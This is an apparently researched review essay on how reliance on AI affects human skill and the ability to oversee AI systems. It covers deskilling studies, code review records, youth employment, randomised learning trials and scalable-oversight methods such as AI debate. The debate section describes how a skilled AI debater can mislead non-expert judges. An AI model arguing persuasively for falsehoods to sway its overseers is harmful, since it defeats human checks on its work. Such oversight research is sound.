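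An October 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. Given the Norwegian and Japanese results, a loss of a fifth within three months is probably not typical. But none of these studies followed doctors who had used AI for nearly all their work for many years. The closest case, reported in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, is a 2018 study of accountants who had relied for more than a decade on automated software that did not use AI. When they lost the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

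### What professionals report about themselves

The same article cites a 2026 survey of US health workers in which 70 percent of nurses and 77 percent of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. This is good evidence that the worry is widespread, but the survey didn't measure whether they had lost any skills. People can also misjudge their own decline, as Gillen's airline pilots did, so a physician who isn't worried may have lost more skill than one who is.

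For *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), Hümmer, Durner and colleagues surveyed students and staff at a German university of applied sciences three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. The share of participants who used AI daily rose from 52.4 to 95.7 percent. The researchers also gave participants four mathematical problems, from a simple percentage to an optimisation problem with several constraints. Those who used ChatGPT for a problem reported whether they thought the answer was right and whether they could prove it.

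On the hardest problem, 47.8 percent of answers were correct, but 82.4 percent of people believed their answer was correct. Fewer felt able to prove it. That suggests many people trust answers they know they can't check, which is a bad position for an overseer.

These results do not show that skill declined. Accuracy fell from 95.2 percent on the easiest problem to 47.8 percent on the hardest, but one would expect lower accuracy on harder problems with or without AI. The survey had no control group, and people joined and dropped out between rounds, so a change in the averages may reflect who answered. The researchers also put the questions about belief and proof only to people who had used ChatGPT but scored all submitted answers, so the 34.6-point gap may compare slightly different groups.

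### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Software companies keep unusually detailed records of who wrote each proposed code change, who approved it and whether anyone later undid it. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

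The company reached its target after ten months. Active developers went from proposing 21.2 changes a month to 44.3, and by the end AI had written about 90 percent of the changes. The researchers attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI and can't say how much of the rest AI caused. The share of reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

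If reviewers had been missing many more serious errors, reverts should have gone up. He et al. therefore take the flat revert figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. The figures are much weaker evidence that people were still reviewing well.

| Share of proposed changes | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
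| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

With this much automated review, AI reviewers may have caught errors that people missed, so a stable revert rate can't be credited to the human reviewers. The revert rate also misses faults that developers fix with a new change instead of a revert, and faults that surface after the study ends.

A more basic problem is that developers revert a faulty change only if they notice the fault. Suppose they merge 1,000 changes, of which 50 are faulty, and they notice and revert 40. The revert rate is 4 percent. Later they merge 2,000 changes, of which 160 are faulty, but they are busier or less skilled and notice and revert only 80. The rate is still 4 percent, but the number of faulty changes left in the code has risen from 10 to 80. A fall in evaluation skill can therefore hold the revert rate down. A better test would be to plant known errors in a sample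 of changes and count how many the reviewers find.

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after the mandate, and most of the added work was approving changes without comment. Reviewers therefore seem to have done as much careful reviewing as before, but spread over far more code. They got less practice writing code themselves, and the study didn't test how this affected their skill.

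Code reviewers elsewhere are also writing fewer comments per line. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36 percent as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024. For changes with no detectable AI use, the figure was 46 percent. Some of those changes may have involved AI that left no trace, or reviewers with too much to read may have cut back on everything. More simple code would also lower comments per line, even if reviewers were just as careful.

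The drop in review comments matters for newcomers because junior developers learn when senior colleagues explain what is wrong with their code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with AI in open-source projects were closed without any explicit review. Changes from contributors with little stake in the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, while the opposite was true of work done without AI. If many of those contributors are beginners, they are missing the corrections they need most.

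### Fewer jobs for young workers in exposed occupations

Newcomers can only learn on the job if someone hires them. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, which runs payroll for millions of US workers. They found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers in the same occupations stayed stable. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI does the work itself rather than helping a person do it.

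In their August 2026 revision, with data up to June, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gap at 19 percent and report that it has steadily widened. They found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. The 19 percent is a relative figure. If employment among young people in less exposed jobs had grown from 100 to 110, a 19 percent gap would mean that their employment in exposed jobs had fallen from 100 to about 89. If employment in less exposed jobs had stayed at 100, the same gap would mean a fall to 81.

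Public data suggest a similar pattern. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the change in young workers' employment in exposed jobs with the change in other jobs, then subtracts the same comparison for older workers. In records that US states collect from employers, this leaves a gap of about 16 percent, to the disadvantage of young workers in exposed jobs. Part of the gap may come from growth in older workers' employment, though the estimate of that growth is imprecise.

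Economists disagree about how much AI has reduced entry-level employment, and *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarises several of the conflicting studies. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment in firms that adopted AI, mainly because those firms hired fewer juniors, not because they dismissed more. Iscenko and Millet found that job postings for junior and senior roles in highly exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. Humlum and Vestergaard concluded that AI adoption was not the main cause of falling early-career employment in Denmark.

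Iscenko and Millet also argue that a general hiring slowdown can look like a loss of entry-level jobs. Suppose a firm has 100 programmers aged 22 to 25, with 25 of each age, and stops hiring at every level. A year later the oldest 25 have turned 26, so the group has shrunk by a quarter even though the firm dismissed no one. Older age groups also lose people as they age, but they gain people from the group below.

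Comparing young people in exposed and unexposed jobs removes this effect only if hiring slowed equally in both. The 2025 analysis partly addresses the possibility of unequal slowdowns: it controls for shocks that hit a whole firm, and its results hold without technology companies. But a firm that froze hiring only for programmers would still distort the comparison. Rising interest rates are another possible explanation for the fall in entry-level hiring, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that they poorly explain why it fell so disproportionately.

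If high interest rates caused the decline in hiring, it should reverse as rates fall, but if AI caused it, hiring could fall further as AI improves. Whatever the cause, a profession that hires few people in their early twenties for several years will have fewer experienced people ten years later. These studies count workers but don't test their skills, so they can't show whether the smaller group of newcomers is also less skilled. Employers who hire fewer people might choose better ones or train them more carefully.

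### Trainees with less to do

Even people who get a training post can lose the practice that used to come with it. Matthew Beane documented this among surgeons in *Shadow Learning* (2019). He spent two years comparing robotic and traditional surgery at five sites, then interviewed people at leading US teaching hospitals. In open surgery, the surgeon needs help, so the trainee takes part and gradually does more. With a surgical robot, one surgeon can control the instruments from a console and needs much less help, so trainees spend a lot of the operation watching.

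Only a minority of the trainees in robotic surgery became competent. They did so by specialising in the robot early, which reduced their general training; by practising outside the operating room, for instance on simulators; and by operating near the limit of their ability with little supervision. Hospital norms discouraged much of this. Beane's evidence comes mainly from observation and interviews, so it is better for explaining how the trainees lost their chance to learn than for measuring how much skill they lacked.

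The robots in these operations had no AI and made no decisions, but like AI, they let an expert work without a beginner's help. A senior lawyer may have taught a junior partly because she needed the junior to write first drafts of contracts. If AI writes those drafts, teaching only adds to the senior lawyer's work. This could also help explain why firms that adopted AI have hired juniors more slowly, although the employment studies don't test it.

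## Randomised trials of learning and working with AI

The Polish colonoscopy study could not separate the effect of AI from other changes at the same time. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people at random to work with or without AI. Both groups live through the same period and, if enough people take part, start out about equally able, so a later difference between them probably comes from the AI.

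A person's score with an AI assistant reflects both the person and the tool. To find out what the person can do, researchers have to take the assistant away, test again, and compare the result with that of people who never had it. Suppose trainee lawyers find 40 percent of the faults in a contract before a course. Afterwards, working unaided, those who took the course with an AI assistant find 55 percent, and those who took it without one find 60 percent. The assistant's users improved by 15 percentage points instead of 20, so they learned a quarter less than they otherwise would have. This is a failure to learn rather than skill decay, because nobody has forgotten anything. Most of the trials so far test for this kind of loss.

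### School maths with and without a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. Each class had four 90-minute sessions during one term. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on exercises, and then they took a closed-book exam with very similar problems.

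The classes differed only in what students could use during practice. Some had just their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4 that did what students asked, even if they asked for the answer. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints and never a full solution. Teachers also gave it the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

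The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* gives the scores behind the published percentages. In the table, the AI groups' scores are the control group's average plus the estimated effect of the tool.

| Practised with | Practice score | Unassisted exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% (48% higher) | 27% (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor | 65% (127% higher) | 32% (no significant difference) |

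The 17 percent figure is relative. It corresponds to about five points out of 100, or roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, so the harm was modest.

When the researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51 percent of the time. But its mistakes don't seem to explain the lower exam scores. If faulty reasoning had misled students, they should have done worst on exam problems that resembled the ones GPT Base got wrong, and they did not. Its arithmetic errors also lowered practice scores about as much as its logical errors, although students should have found the arithmetic errors easier to catch. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were mostly copying. The chat logs support this, since students' most common request to GPT Base was for the answer.

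The students did not notice the effect on their learning. GPT Base users did not think they had learned less than the control group, and GPT Tutor users wrongly thought they had done better on the exam.

GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but left exam scores unchanged. This is good evidence that a better-designed tool can prevent the harm, but not that it teaches more than a textbook does. The trial also doesn't separate the effects of GPT Tutor's hints from those of its access to correct solutions. The hints are the more likely reason for the difference, because GPT Base's mistakes seemed to have little effect on exam scores.

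### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin ran a smaller trial at Anthropic, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none had used before. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request.

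Participants then took a quiz without AI. Shen and Tamkin asked them to find faults, read code and explain concepts, and left out questions about writing code, because people need the tested skills to supervise code written by AI. Their trial therefore comes closer to measuring evaluation skill than most others.

The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points or 0.74 standard deviations. The paper reports the gap as 17 percent, and Anthropic's summary gives average scores of 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference could be due to chance. The assistant did help people finish, as all 26 who had it completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

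The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading. People without AI ran into a median of three errors while working, compared with one for people with AI, and more of their errors involved the concepts on the quiz. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors taught the group without AI to debug. This is plausible, but they did not plan the breakdown by question type in advance. If they are right, an assistant that writes working code the first time deprives its user of experience that would help them catch later mistakes.

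Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
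| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people who used the assistant to understand the code averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as programmers without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33 percent. But the groups are small, and people chose how to use the assistant. Stronger programmers may be more curious about concepts and need less ready-made code, so they might have scored well with any approach.

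Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic describes the group as mostly junior. The participants were beginners only at Trio. People without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, so even experienced programmers seem to learn less about a new tool when they have AI do the work.

The size of the effect is uncertain. A pilot with 20 people had found a gap of 1.7 standard deviations, more than twice the gap in the main trial, and small trials often exaggerate effects. In an earlier pilot, 35 percent of the people in the group without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings only reduced this to about 25 percent, so Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

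*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar result for 55 students. Those with ChatGPT scored lower on a retention quiz, both right after the session and later. Right after the session, 48 percent of them could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85 percent of students who had worked without AI. The recall question partly tests who typed the code, and students can forget a line and still have the skill to write it. The ChatGPT users also spent about half as long on one of the tasks, so they may have learned less because they stopped sooner.

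### Giving up after ten minutes of help

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested 1,222 American adults in three online experiments that took about 13 to 15 minutes each. Some participants had a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solution to each problem, so typing "answer?" was enough to get it. After 11 or 12 fraction problems, or five reading questions, the researchers removed the assistant without warning. Everyone was then given three more problems to solve alone and could skip any of them.

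| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after losing AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after losing AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The original fractions experiment has a flaw that the researchers acknowledge. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could qualify by asking the AI. This left 185 of 191 people with AI and only 120 of 163 without it, so the control group was stronger. When the researchers repeated the experiment with an ability test at the start, the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to six, and the difference in skipping could have been chance. The evidence that people give up more easily therefore comes mainly from the reading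 experiment, which is the smallest.

Adults are also unlikely to have lost their knowledge of fractions in ten minutes. The people without AI had just worked through a dozen problems, while many of the others had been copying answers, so part of the gap may be due to a lack of warm-up. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slow and tiring by comparison. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so a participant who felt this way lost no money by skipping problems. A doctor or an engineer would have more reason to keep going. The researchers tested people immediately and don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

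After the repeated fractions experiment, the researchers asked participants how they had used the assistant. The 61 percent who mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems. The 27 percent who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as people who never had AI.

The remaining 12 percent said they had not used the assistant at all, and they solved 89 percent of the problems. That was 12 points higher than the control group, which also worked without AI, and it suggests that people who ignore an assistant are more able or more motivated to begin with. The same could be true, to a lesser degree, of people who ask for hints, so hints may be less harmless than they look. A pretest of three easy problems found no significant differences between the groups, but such a short test could easily miss them.

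*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, has the same problem. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked, but this may be because weaker solvers asked more often.

### Trials in which AI did no harm or helped

The main contrary result comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). In a supervised room, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. Some students were allowed to use any AI tool, and about 70 percent of them did.

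Students who had been free to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group's 56.3 percent on a test without AI straight afterwards. That test had only five multiple-choice questions, so the gain amounts to about a third of a question per student. A week later, the students who had had access to AI were still 3.9 points ahead, and graders rated their unaided essays 0.24 standard deviations better.

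These results may differ from those in Turkey because the AI took over different work. Students without AI reported spending more than half their learning time on writing. Those with AI spent a little less on writing and more on reading and searching, which was good preparation for a test of facts. In the maths and programming trials, the assistant could do the kind of work that the later test required. AI may do the most harm to the skill it replaces and free up time for other skills. The better essays a week later don't fully fit this explanation, although students who know more about a topic can also write about it better.

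How students used AI seemed to matter in this trial too. Those who asked it to explain concepts kept their gains, while those who asked it to write the essay lost their advantage within a week. But only 9 percent of the AI users relied on it purely to do the work, which is around seven people if about half the students had access.

An older trial, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), also found no harm. Beginners who learned programming with an AI code generator did about as well on later tests without it as those who had learned without one. They did slightly better after a week, though chance could explain that difference. They still practised modifying code by hand between the tasks where they could generate it.

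In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), adults who had used AI did no worse once it was taken away, and those with less education kept a modest part of their gains. The follow-up came immediately and did not include a new task requiring the same skills, so the paper does not call this learning.

Contractor and Reyes report that Autor and colleagues tested an AI drafting assistant with patent lawyers, who are closer to the overseers companies will rely on. It improved the later unassisted work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps senior lawyers can recognise what is good about a draft and learn from it, while juniors can't yet. Junior lawyers most need to improve, though their work did not necessarily get worse.

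### What customer-service agents kept during outages

The best evidence that people can learn from AI at work comes from a study of 5,172 customer-service agents. An AI tool suggested replies during live chats, and the agents decided whether to use them. With the tool, they resolved 15 percent more problems an hour, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) contrasts this study with the Turkish maths trial.

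The AI tool occasionally failed for a few minutes to a few hours. According to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*, agents who had been using it still outperformed those who never had, even during these outages. Agents who lost the tool after one month were hardly faster than before they had it, while those who lost it after three months were clearly faster.

Agents who had followed the suggestions most closely kept the most of their gains, and those who had mostly ignored the suggestions kept none. In the maths trial, by contrast, copying seemed to harm learning. Tsipursky argues that an agent who sends a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts and can apply the lesson to the next case, while a student who copies a solution skips the practice. Another difference is that an agent can reuse a good reply almost word for word, but the answer to one equation doesn't help with the next.

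The study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The company introduced the tool gradually and, except in a small pilot, did not choose at random who got it. Outages were rare, and the chats that came in during them may have been unusual. The researchers could measure how long those chats took but not whether the agent solved the customer's problem. The agents had become faster even without the tool, but it is less clear whether they also gave better answers.

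### Do hints and guided tutoring protect learning?

In nearly all of these studies, people who used AI to understand something did better afterwards than people who used it to get the work done. But as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, most trials randomised only access to AI and let participants choose how to use it. Their comparisons between these two kinds of use are therefore no better as evidence than an ordinary observational study.

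In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), a typical example, AI helped people play a game while they had it but gave them no reliable advantage afterwards. But players who had explained their thinking to the AI on at least 40 percent of their turns later beat the control group. Thoughtful players may be more inclined to explain their thinking, so telling everyone to do it might achieve little. People who had used AI also rated their unassisted play as more successful than the control group rated its own, although they had played no better overall.

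The Turkish trial avoids this problem because the researchers decided which classes got the tutor. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) also avoids it. Pardos and Bhandari randomly gave 274 people working on algebra or statistics hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help. Only the ChatGPT hints led to significantly more learning than no help, but the two kinds of hints did not differ significantly from each other, so the trial does not show that ChatGPT's were better.

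The two trials are good evidence that hints avoid most of the harm that ready-made answers do to learners, but weaker evidence that hints add any benefit, since the Turkish tutor did not raise exam scores. Both trials also took away the learner's choice between hints and answers. Students could not get GPT Tutor to reveal the answer, but an employee with a general-purpose chatbot can always ask for one, and most of Liu's participants did.

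### Comparing the trials

The table gives the difference from people who never had AI. Standard deviations (SD) make the results roughly comparable, although the tests differ greatly.

| Study | People | Exposure to AI | Kind of help | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | School students | Part of four 90-minute sessions | Chatbot that gives answers | 0.19 SD lower |
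| Bastani and colleagues | School students | Part of four 90-minute sessions | Guided tutor | No significant difference |
| Shen and Tamkin | Programmers new to a library | Up to 35 minutes | Chatbot that can write the code | 0.74 SD lower |
| Liu and colleagues, repeated fractions | Adults online | About 10 minutes | Chatbot that gives answers | 0.20 SD lower |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | Adults online | About 10 minutes | Chatbot that gives answers | 0.42 SD lower |
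| Contractor and Reyes | Undergraduates | Up to 35 minutes | Any AI tool | 0.28 SD higher, and 0.21 SD higher after a week |
| Customer-service study (not randomised) | Agents, many of them new | Months | Suggested replies | Faster chats during outages |

Participants in these trials used AI only very briefly. Even the Turkish students had only six hours of sessions in total, including the teacher's review and the exam. Multiplying a loss from ten minutes of help by years of daily use would be a mistake, because the loss could build up or people could learn when to put the assistant aside.

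Longer studies exist, but they are not randomised. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform over nearly three years and concluded that generative AI had reduced both the time students spent on problems and what they learned from them. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. It linked a style of practice that it associates with AI to slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on elite competition rosters. This would fit with strong programmers using AI to practise more and weaker ones using it to practise less, though the elite may differ in many other ways.

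The trials also provide little evidence about experts losing skills they already have. Most participants were learning something new or doing a simple task, so the results can't be used to estimate how much skill an experienced radiologist would lose. The patent lawyers are the main exception.

Most of the tests asked people to do the work, such as solving an equation or writing an essay, rather than check it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) argues for testing whether people can still judge new claims for themselves after using AI to check others. It cites a study in which people's accuracy on new items, measured right after they used AI, fell over several weeks. Of the trials in the table, only Shen and Tamkin's asked people to find faults in code. Even that is easier than oversight in one respect, because people given a debugging question usually know there is a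 fault to find.

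## Tests of whether people can judge work they cannot do

Lost practice threatens oversight only if people who can no longer do a job also get worse at judging it. If judging work does not depend on being able to do it, a law firm could let its lawyers forget how to draft contracts and still rely on them to check an AI system's drafts. The firm would need lawyers who can draft only when a person had to take over the work.

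In everyday life, people often seem able to judge work they cannot do. People who can't cook know when soup is too salty, and film critics rarely make films. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 is right.

Some faults don't show in the result. A diner can taste too much salt but may not be able to tell that the kitchen left the rice out overnight. Someone who has worked in a kitchen is more likely to ask. Many coaches and referees used to play, so they are not clear examples of people who judge without having done the work.

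Mitchell and colleagues think the ability to judge work is linked to the ability to do it. They argue that an agent's overseer has to assess each decision as an expert in the task would, and that people need solid knowledge of a field before they can step in when automation fails. But they also cite experienced developers who assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These developers could do the work themselves, so that ability alone isn't enough to make someone good at checking it.

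### Knowing about arrows and making them

*An empirical comparison of knowledge and skill* (Kightley, Reyes-García and colleagues, 2013) is one of the few studies that directly compare what people know with what they can do. The researchers gave a true-or-false quiz to 43 heads of household among the Tsimane' of Bolivia. The 15 men answered questions about which woods, feathers and plants are used to make bows and arrows, and the 28 women about which plants dye the thread for carrying bags. Each person then lent the researchers their best arrow or bag, and the makers in each village ranked the items from best to worst.

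People who did well on the quiz did not make better arrows or bags. If anything, their items ranked slightly lower, though that could be chance. The study was small, and the researchers calculated that it had only a 43 percent chance of detecting a real link. The quiz also asked about materials rather than the qualities people used to judge the work. Women said they judged a bag by how tight and intricate the weave was, and men judged an arrow mainly by its straightness and balance.

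The result is a reason not to use a written test to decide who is competent to do a job. It is weaker evidence about evaluation skill, because knowing which plant gives a red dye is different from telling a good bag from a bad one. The villagers did show evaluation skill when they ranked the items, agreeing with each other far more than chance would produce. But everyone who ranked the items also made them. It would be useful to compare how well the worst and best arrow makers ranked the others' arrows.

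In the village with the closest ties to town, many men had given up bows for rifles and fishing rods. Kightley and colleagues excluded the men there because too few usable arrows remained. Those who had stopped making arrows would have been the most informative judges.

### Marketing staff checking an AI's analysis

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested people who knew the subject of an AI's work but not its methods. Ten marketing and sales professionals, none of whom had worked in programming or data science, read an AI model's analyses of sales data from an imaginary television company and listed the faults they found. Virk and Liu hid the code and made sure the written explanations matched it. To keep participants alert, they warned them in every task that the AI often made mistakes, paid the three best performers $6 on top of the basic $8, and had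 everyone restate the AI's method in their own words.

All ten participants still missed some faults that could have led to a bad decision, and they found none of the faults consistently. For example, when asked to maximise sales, the AI considered only the levels of spending and other factors that the company had already tried, and nobody objected. Most participants also failed to notice that the AI had ignored holidays when explaining sudden peaks in sales, although marketers know a lot about holidays. They noticed wrong steps more often than missing ones, much as a doctor can more easily reject an AI tool's false alarm than find a bleed it missed.

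A lack of technical skill can't explain every missed fault, since some took no technical skill to spot. The study also had no comparison group of data scientists, who might have missed some of the same faults.

In a second survey, with 18 people, Virk and Liu laid out the AI's answers as separate steps. On one task, the AI had tested only $1,000 when it was supposed to search prices between $800 and $1,200. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed this, compared with five of ten in the first survey. When each step also came with two alternative methods, four of nine noticed, although the alternatives seemed to help on some other tasks. Better presentation can make a plain error easier to see, but participants often struggled to judge whether a technical alternative was an improvement.

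*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) compared programmers who debugged code with a language model to programmers who debugged without one. Novices did much better with the model, while experienced programmers did somewhat better without it. Overall, the people without AI solved more tasks and submitted fewer wrong fixes. Some AI users may have accepted bad suggestions because they couldn't recognise them, but the study measured only how well people fixed code, not how well they judged the model's advice.

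### Science questions that experts get wrong

GPQA, the test of doctoral-level science questions, gives a better idea of what training in a field adds. The questions are multiple-choice, so a person has to tell the right answer from three plausible wrong ones, which is close to judging. David Rein and colleagues, who created the test in 2023, found that experts with PhDs in the subject got about 65 percent right. Highly skilled people from other fields scored 34 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question on average.

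AI models have since overtaken the experts. GPT-4 scored 39 percent in late 2023, according to the World Economic Forum article on the oversight paradox, and by 2026 the leading model scored about 94 percent.

Suppose an expert who is right 65 percent of the time and a model that is right 94 percent of the time answer GPQA questions separately, and their errors are unrelated. The model is right and the expert wrong on 0.94 × 0.35, or about 33 percent, of questions. The expert is right and the model wrong on 0.65 × 0.06, or about 4 percent. An expert who overruled the model at every disagreement would replace a right answer with a wrong one about eight times as often as the reverse. To be useful, the expert has to find the fault in the model's reasoning, which GPQA doesn't test.

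Even people who have done the work can miss a fault in it. The physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague collected 50 unpublished research problems, each about a day's work for someone at the top of the field. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to solve nearly 90 percent of them. The researchers then gave Astra the human solutions and prompted it to find its errors. Its response attributed the mistakes to the humans, and it turned out to have solved 49 of the 50 problems.

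Andreas Karch, who had written one of the faulty solutions, now puts one of his old papers through the model every day to look for errors. He could recognise his mistake once the model pointed it out, but had not found it himself. Published tests have the same problem. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) describes an audit in which Yale physicists re-graded leading physics benchmarks. They found that the benchmarks were faulty and that the best models were already close to the top, despite official scores as low as 32 percent.

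### AI critics and debates

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. One approach is to have one AI model criticise another's work. If an expert can recognise an error that an AI points out, perhaps a non-expert can too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The critiques also described problems that didn't exist, and readers need some skill to dismiss these.

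In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. The hope is that the judge can spot a false claim more easily when an equally capable opponent attacks it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people who were not experts in the topics. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules).

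Some people chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Others questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the people began with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
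|---|---|---|
| Single AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by 16 points, but much of that gain may not reflect learning, because people who simply dropped a wrong belief and guessed would have risen from 41 to 50 percent. Judging by the percentages, the one-judge debate group had about 90 people, too few for its 57.6 percent accuracy to be clearly better than chance. The voting results are stronger, although they come from regrouping answers that people had already given.

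If three judges are each right 57.6 percent of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right about 61 percent of the time. But if a skilled debater has misled them so that each is right only 41 percent of the time, the majority is right 37 percent of the time. A panel of non-experts therefore adds protection only if the debate has already moved most of them towards the truth.

Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. Judges who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 after the debate did better, with 75 percent right, but they made only 28 percent of the judgements. An organisation could accept those answers and send the rest to experts, who would have less work but still handle most of the cases.

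Replacing the human judges with weaker AI models did not work reliably. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though this could be due to chance. When several copies of the same model deliberated, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one. The opposite was true in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models.

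The comparison with a single adviser may also overstate the benefit of debate, because an adviser assigned to argue for a falsehood in many sessions is a much worse source than a good model giving its best answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) makes this objection and reports two studies in which assistance for human judges had no overall advantage. It also reports no known published test in which a method of this kind had beaten letting people consult a leading model. If the model is already right more than nine times out of ten, a non-expert can't easily improve on it by judging arguments.

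Debate seems to work best when the AI debaters know something the judge doesn't. Carro and colleagues write that debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge, but that results have otherwise been mixed. A quotation gives the judge something to check. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debates about COVID-19 in which judges saw the arguments but not the sources behind them. Such judges can check whether an argument is consistent, but not whether its evidence is real.

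### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics offers the strongest case for judging work without being able to do it. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof as code. The proof assistant checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. If it accepts the proof, the theorem is true, and no person has to follow the argument.

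Having experts grade AI systems' work takes a lot of their time. In October 2026, the First Proof (2026) project brought together 30 expert reviewers for two days to grade five AI systems' solutions to ten research problems, each with a known solution of 12 pages or fewer. That is 60 person-days for at most 50 solutions. The same month, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Grading them at that rate would take roughly 870 person-days, and probably more, since research papers can be much longer.

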